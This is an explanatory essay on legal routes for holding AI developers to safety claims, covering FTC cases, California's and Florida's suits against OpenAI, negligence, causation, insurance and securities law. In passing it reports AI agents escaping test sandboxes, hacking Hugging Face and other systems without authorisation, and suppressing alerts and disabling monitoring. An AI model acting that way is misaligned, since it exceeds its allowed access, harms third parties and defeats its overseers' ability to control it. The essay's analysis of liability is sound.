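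Claims about testing are among the easiest to challenge. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised its software as "the world's first robot lawyer", of never having tested whether the software performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises thorough testing must have tested its model thoroughly, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

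Deception law protects people who might act on a claim, but many victims of an AI accident will not have acted on one. Hugging Face, for example, was not hacked because it relied on a claim in a blog post. The ban on *unfair* practices suits such bystanders better because it covers substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid, unless the benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury.

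### Facebook's privacy promises

The FTC has already spent years trying to hold a large technology company to voluntary promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of misleading users about privacy. Facebook had told people they could limit who saw their information, then changed the site in December 2009 so that some of what they had hidden became public. It had also put a "Verified" badge on certain apps and claimed to have checked their security, but the FTC said it had not.

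Facebook accepted a 20-year FTC order, which became final in 2012. The company paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first act of deception. The order banned further misrepresentations about privacy and required an outside assessor to examine Facebook's privacy programme every two years. It made Facebook's voluntary promise a legal duty, with penalties for breaking it.

In 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, partly by deceiving users about how much data about them apps could get through their friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 33 days of its 2018 revenue, and to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it too lenient.

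The case shows that the FTC can eventually make a broken promise expensive, but doing so took about eight years from the first complaint. The outside assessments didn't help much. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired for them, found Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period in which Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. If the FTC put an AI developer under a similar order today, the penalties would apply only to later breaches, and the developer might have replaced its models many times by then.

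### California's case against OpenAI

States can usually seek fines for a first offence. Bonta filed his case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation, the company it controls and up to 100 defendants whom he may name later. The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. In a case brought by the state, a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public.

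The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to keep models from breaking out and doing damage. It also alleges that OpenAI gave people the impression that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

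The state calls these statements misleading. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing models, did not follow its own internal policies, and continued despite having evidence that its containment was too weak. The state adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

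These are much better targets than Taylor's sentence, because the state can use logs to check whether anyone was monitoring a test. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, which the state mostly paraphrases in its introduction and which may have been hedged. OpenAI could also argue that people who use ChatGPT to draft emails do not choose it for the quality of its sandboxes, though business customers who connect agents to their own systems probably do care about that.

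Bonta also relies on what OpenAI has disclosed since July. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. Both support his argument that the danger continues, but they are weaker proof that OpenAI's earlier statements were false when it made them. If courts treat such disclosures as admissions of wrongdoing, companies will have a reason to publish less.

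The allegation of unfair practices does not depend on anyone having been misled. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI let its agents get into other people's systems without authorisation, including software repositories, websites and government databases. In one example, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack. The state also describes an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

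The second claim is public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could answer that testing for dangerous abilities has a high social value because it shows developers which models to hold back. But Bonta objects to the containment, and OpenAI could presumably have learned as much from a test with a better sandbox.

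American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to apply nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. Bonta is suing in California, where the precedent is more favorable to him, and over OpenAI's own conduct rather than what customers did with its product. He would still need to persuade a judge that a danger remains for the court to remove now that OpenAI has tightened its controls.

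The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and to develop and test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to restore money or property it obtained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

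The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In a case about surgical mesh, California courts counted each piece of written marketing that Johnson & Johnson had used to mislead doctors and patients. An appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022. OpenAI communicates with hundreds of millions of people, so the method of counting may matter more than the amount per violation.

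*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the lawsuit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also thinks discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public may never see that account if the case settles before trial.

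Bonta says OpenAI has resisted giving such an account voluntarily. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Myrow's programme that the company had not stonewalled, had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps.

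Pusateri's point about other developers may be fair, but it's a weak legal defence, just as a driver can't escape a speeding fine by showing that others were speeding too. It may matter more when a judge decides what precautions were reasonable. No court has ruled on any of California's claims.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. If OpenAI privately decided to keep a category of incidents quiet, that statement would be much easier to attack as deceptive than a claim about its priorities.

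### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged effects on its users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The defendants are five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for conduct he calls reckless and wilful. Personal liability gives executives a much stronger reason to listen to their safety teams than company liability does.

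On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the trial ends. His most ambitious demand is for OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval from a third party. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting how safe and accurate it is, presenting it as having human attributes it lacks, and letting it prolong conversations to keep people engaged.

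Uthmeier uses the executives' warnings as evidence. Altman had told the UN Security Council five days earlier that companies should not train models unless they could "make an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Florida offers in its motion to help him keep to that standard. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* explains that a party seeking an emergency order normally has to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Florida argues that it only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning, because the state's consumer law expressly allows injunctions.

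Even on that easier standard, the demand about new models fits the case poorly. Most of the June lawsuit concerns conversations with ChatGPT, and an order against unapproved model development would address a different danger. OpenAI could also object that a county judge in Florida should not decide which models engineers in San Francisco may train for customers around the world. The demands about minors and marketing in Florida are stronger.

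OpenAI responded by pointing to the training pause it had announced three days earlier and said it was willing to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies. The judge had not yet ruled on the request when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported on it in late September.

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in mid-October. MediaPost reported that Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November and asked for a halt to further AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems.

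### The federal inquiry

An FTC inquiry can cover the whole industry, unlike the state lawsuits against OpenAI. The agency opened one in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. According to a senior official cited in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), it covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October, the latest step to become public. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that it also asked for marketing materials and plans to seek testimony from top executives. With the marketing materials and safety documents, investigators can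 compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time, which is how they would build a deception case.

A subpoena is not an accusation, and such inquiries can take years. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's new AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it. His aims of promoting the American AI industry and policing it may conflict, though that doesn't mean he will go easy on the companies.

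### Negligence and a company's own rules

People who have been harmed can sue a developer for negligence without proving that it broke a promise. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would, that the breach caused their harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

The duty is easiest to establish when the developer knew of a danger to a particular person. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that she alerted OpenAI to him, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating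 bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. British Columbia alleges in its own suit, mentioned in tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass shooting at a school. A court could find that OpenAI should have acted in cases like these even if its policies had promised only that it "may" contact the police.

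A voluntary promise can also create a duty. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on a task that protects others must do it with reasonable care if doing it badly increases the danger or people rely on it. A volunteer lifeguard, for example, has no duty to take on the role but can be liable for wandering off while people are swimming. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains allegations that could support such a claim. Lines quotes Altman's assurance that OpenAI was committed to doing more on safety, and alleges that the company did not follow through. He also alleges that Altman overruled OpenAI's safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into one week. OpenAI has denied cutting corners on that model.

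Plaintiffs often struggle to prove that they relied on a company's safety claims. Parents may let a teenager use ChatGPT because OpenAI said it had protections for children, but it is harder to believe that Hugging Face relaxed its own security because OpenAI had promised to contain its agents.

A published safety framework is useful evidence on whether a company breached its duty. If the framework names loss of control as a risk, the company can hardly argue later that the risk was unforeseeable. If it requires a particular test, the company has conceded that the test was practical. Judges generally let jurors see a company's internal rules for these purposes but do not treat them as the legal standard, because otherwise a company with unusually strict rules would be worse off than a careless one.

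The company can use the same document in its defence by showing that it followed a detailed policy similar to its competitors'. That evidence helps but isn't conclusive. In 1932 an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs had none. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a sensible precaution. If every developer's framework has weak safeguards against agents escaping from tests, a jury could find every developer careless.

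The type of damage can also be an obstacle, because courts often refuse to compensate a stranger who has lost only money, with no injury to people or property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, nearby businesses lost customers because thousands of residents had moved out. California's Supreme Court decided in 2019 that the businesses could not recover these losses by suing for negligence. If a rogue AI agent shut down an online marketplace for a week, the traders who lost sales might also be unable to recover their losses.

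### Proving what caused the harm

Suppose a developer promises two rounds of tests but skips the second, and a criminal then uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital has to show that the second round would probably have revealed the problem, that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back, and that the criminal would not have managed the attack some other way.

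Suppose these probabilities are, on the evidence, 80%, 75% and 75%, each assuming the earlier steps hold. The chance that the skipped tests made the difference is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 45%. A civil plaintiff must usually show that its claim is more likely than not to be true, so the hospital would lose even though each step in its argument was likely. Jurors rarely multiply probabilities like this, but a good defence lawyer will attack each step separately.

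The last link is often the weakest, because the criminal might have used a competitor's model or a downloaded one that nobody can trace. The developer holds most of the evidence on the other links, so a plaintiff depends on discovery to get it. Causation is much simpler when agents break out of a test, because no customer or criminal stands between the company and the harm, and the logs record what the agents did.

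Plaintiffs can avoid some questions about how careful a company was by suing over a defective product, as Florida and Doe have done, but they must then persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI. In the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, Robin Feldman of UC Law San Francisco says the underlying question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. She expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against what fixing it would do to the product. A filter that blocked every medical question, for example, would prevent some bad advice but also a great deal of good advice. Plaintiffs must also prove that the defect caused their harm.

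### Harm that nobody can pay for

Lawsuits do little to compensate victims or deter developers when the damage far exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model causes $1 trillion of damage, and a court could recover at most $100 billion from its developer. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million would be worth buying, but the threat of lawsuits would not make the developer buy it. A high stock-market valuation doesn't change this much, because most of it would vanish after such a disaster.

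Insurance could make more money available to pay claims, and insurers would have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards and charge careless companies more. For now, many insurers seem to prefer to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times had earlier reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, less than a third of California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage.

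Insurance exclusions leave developers to pay for their own accidents, which should make them more careful as long as they can afford the damages. When damages exceed what a developer can pay, exclusions deprive victims of insurance money without giving anyone more reason to take care. California also bars insurers from covering losses that a policyholder causes wilfully. If a court agreed with Bonta that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public, the company's insurers might refuse to pay for that reason alone.

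American nuclear operators have to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and in exchange the law limits the operators' liability. Lawmakers could set up a similar system for AI, and the shared fund would give each developer a direct interest in how careful the others are. But a cap on liability would bring back the problem in the example above for any accident whose damage exceeded the cap.

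### What companies tell investors

Investors have strong legal rights if a company makes misleading safety claims when it sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, those who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration document contained a materially false statement or omitted something needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The company's directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

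Damages in these lawsuits can be far larger than any penalty under SB 53. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November offering. If its shares fell 10% below the offering price because a safety statement in the offering document turned out to be false, buyers who still held them could claim up to about $8.1 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

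Warning investors about a risk is a good defence only if the harm has not already happened. Facebook paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $100 million in 2019 because it had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew this had already happened. A developer would be in similar trouble if its agents had broken into other companies and its filing warned only that they might. Material lawsuits also belong in these filings, so OpenAI would probably have to describe the California and Florida cases before going public.

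Vague statements are as hard to challenge in investor lawsuits as in consumer law, and judges have dismissed many investors' claims over phrases similar to Taylor's. Investors also sue over the fall in the value of their shares, not harm to anyone else. If a false safety claim led to a cyberattack on a hospital, the shareholders might recover billions from the company, but the patients would still have to prove negligence.
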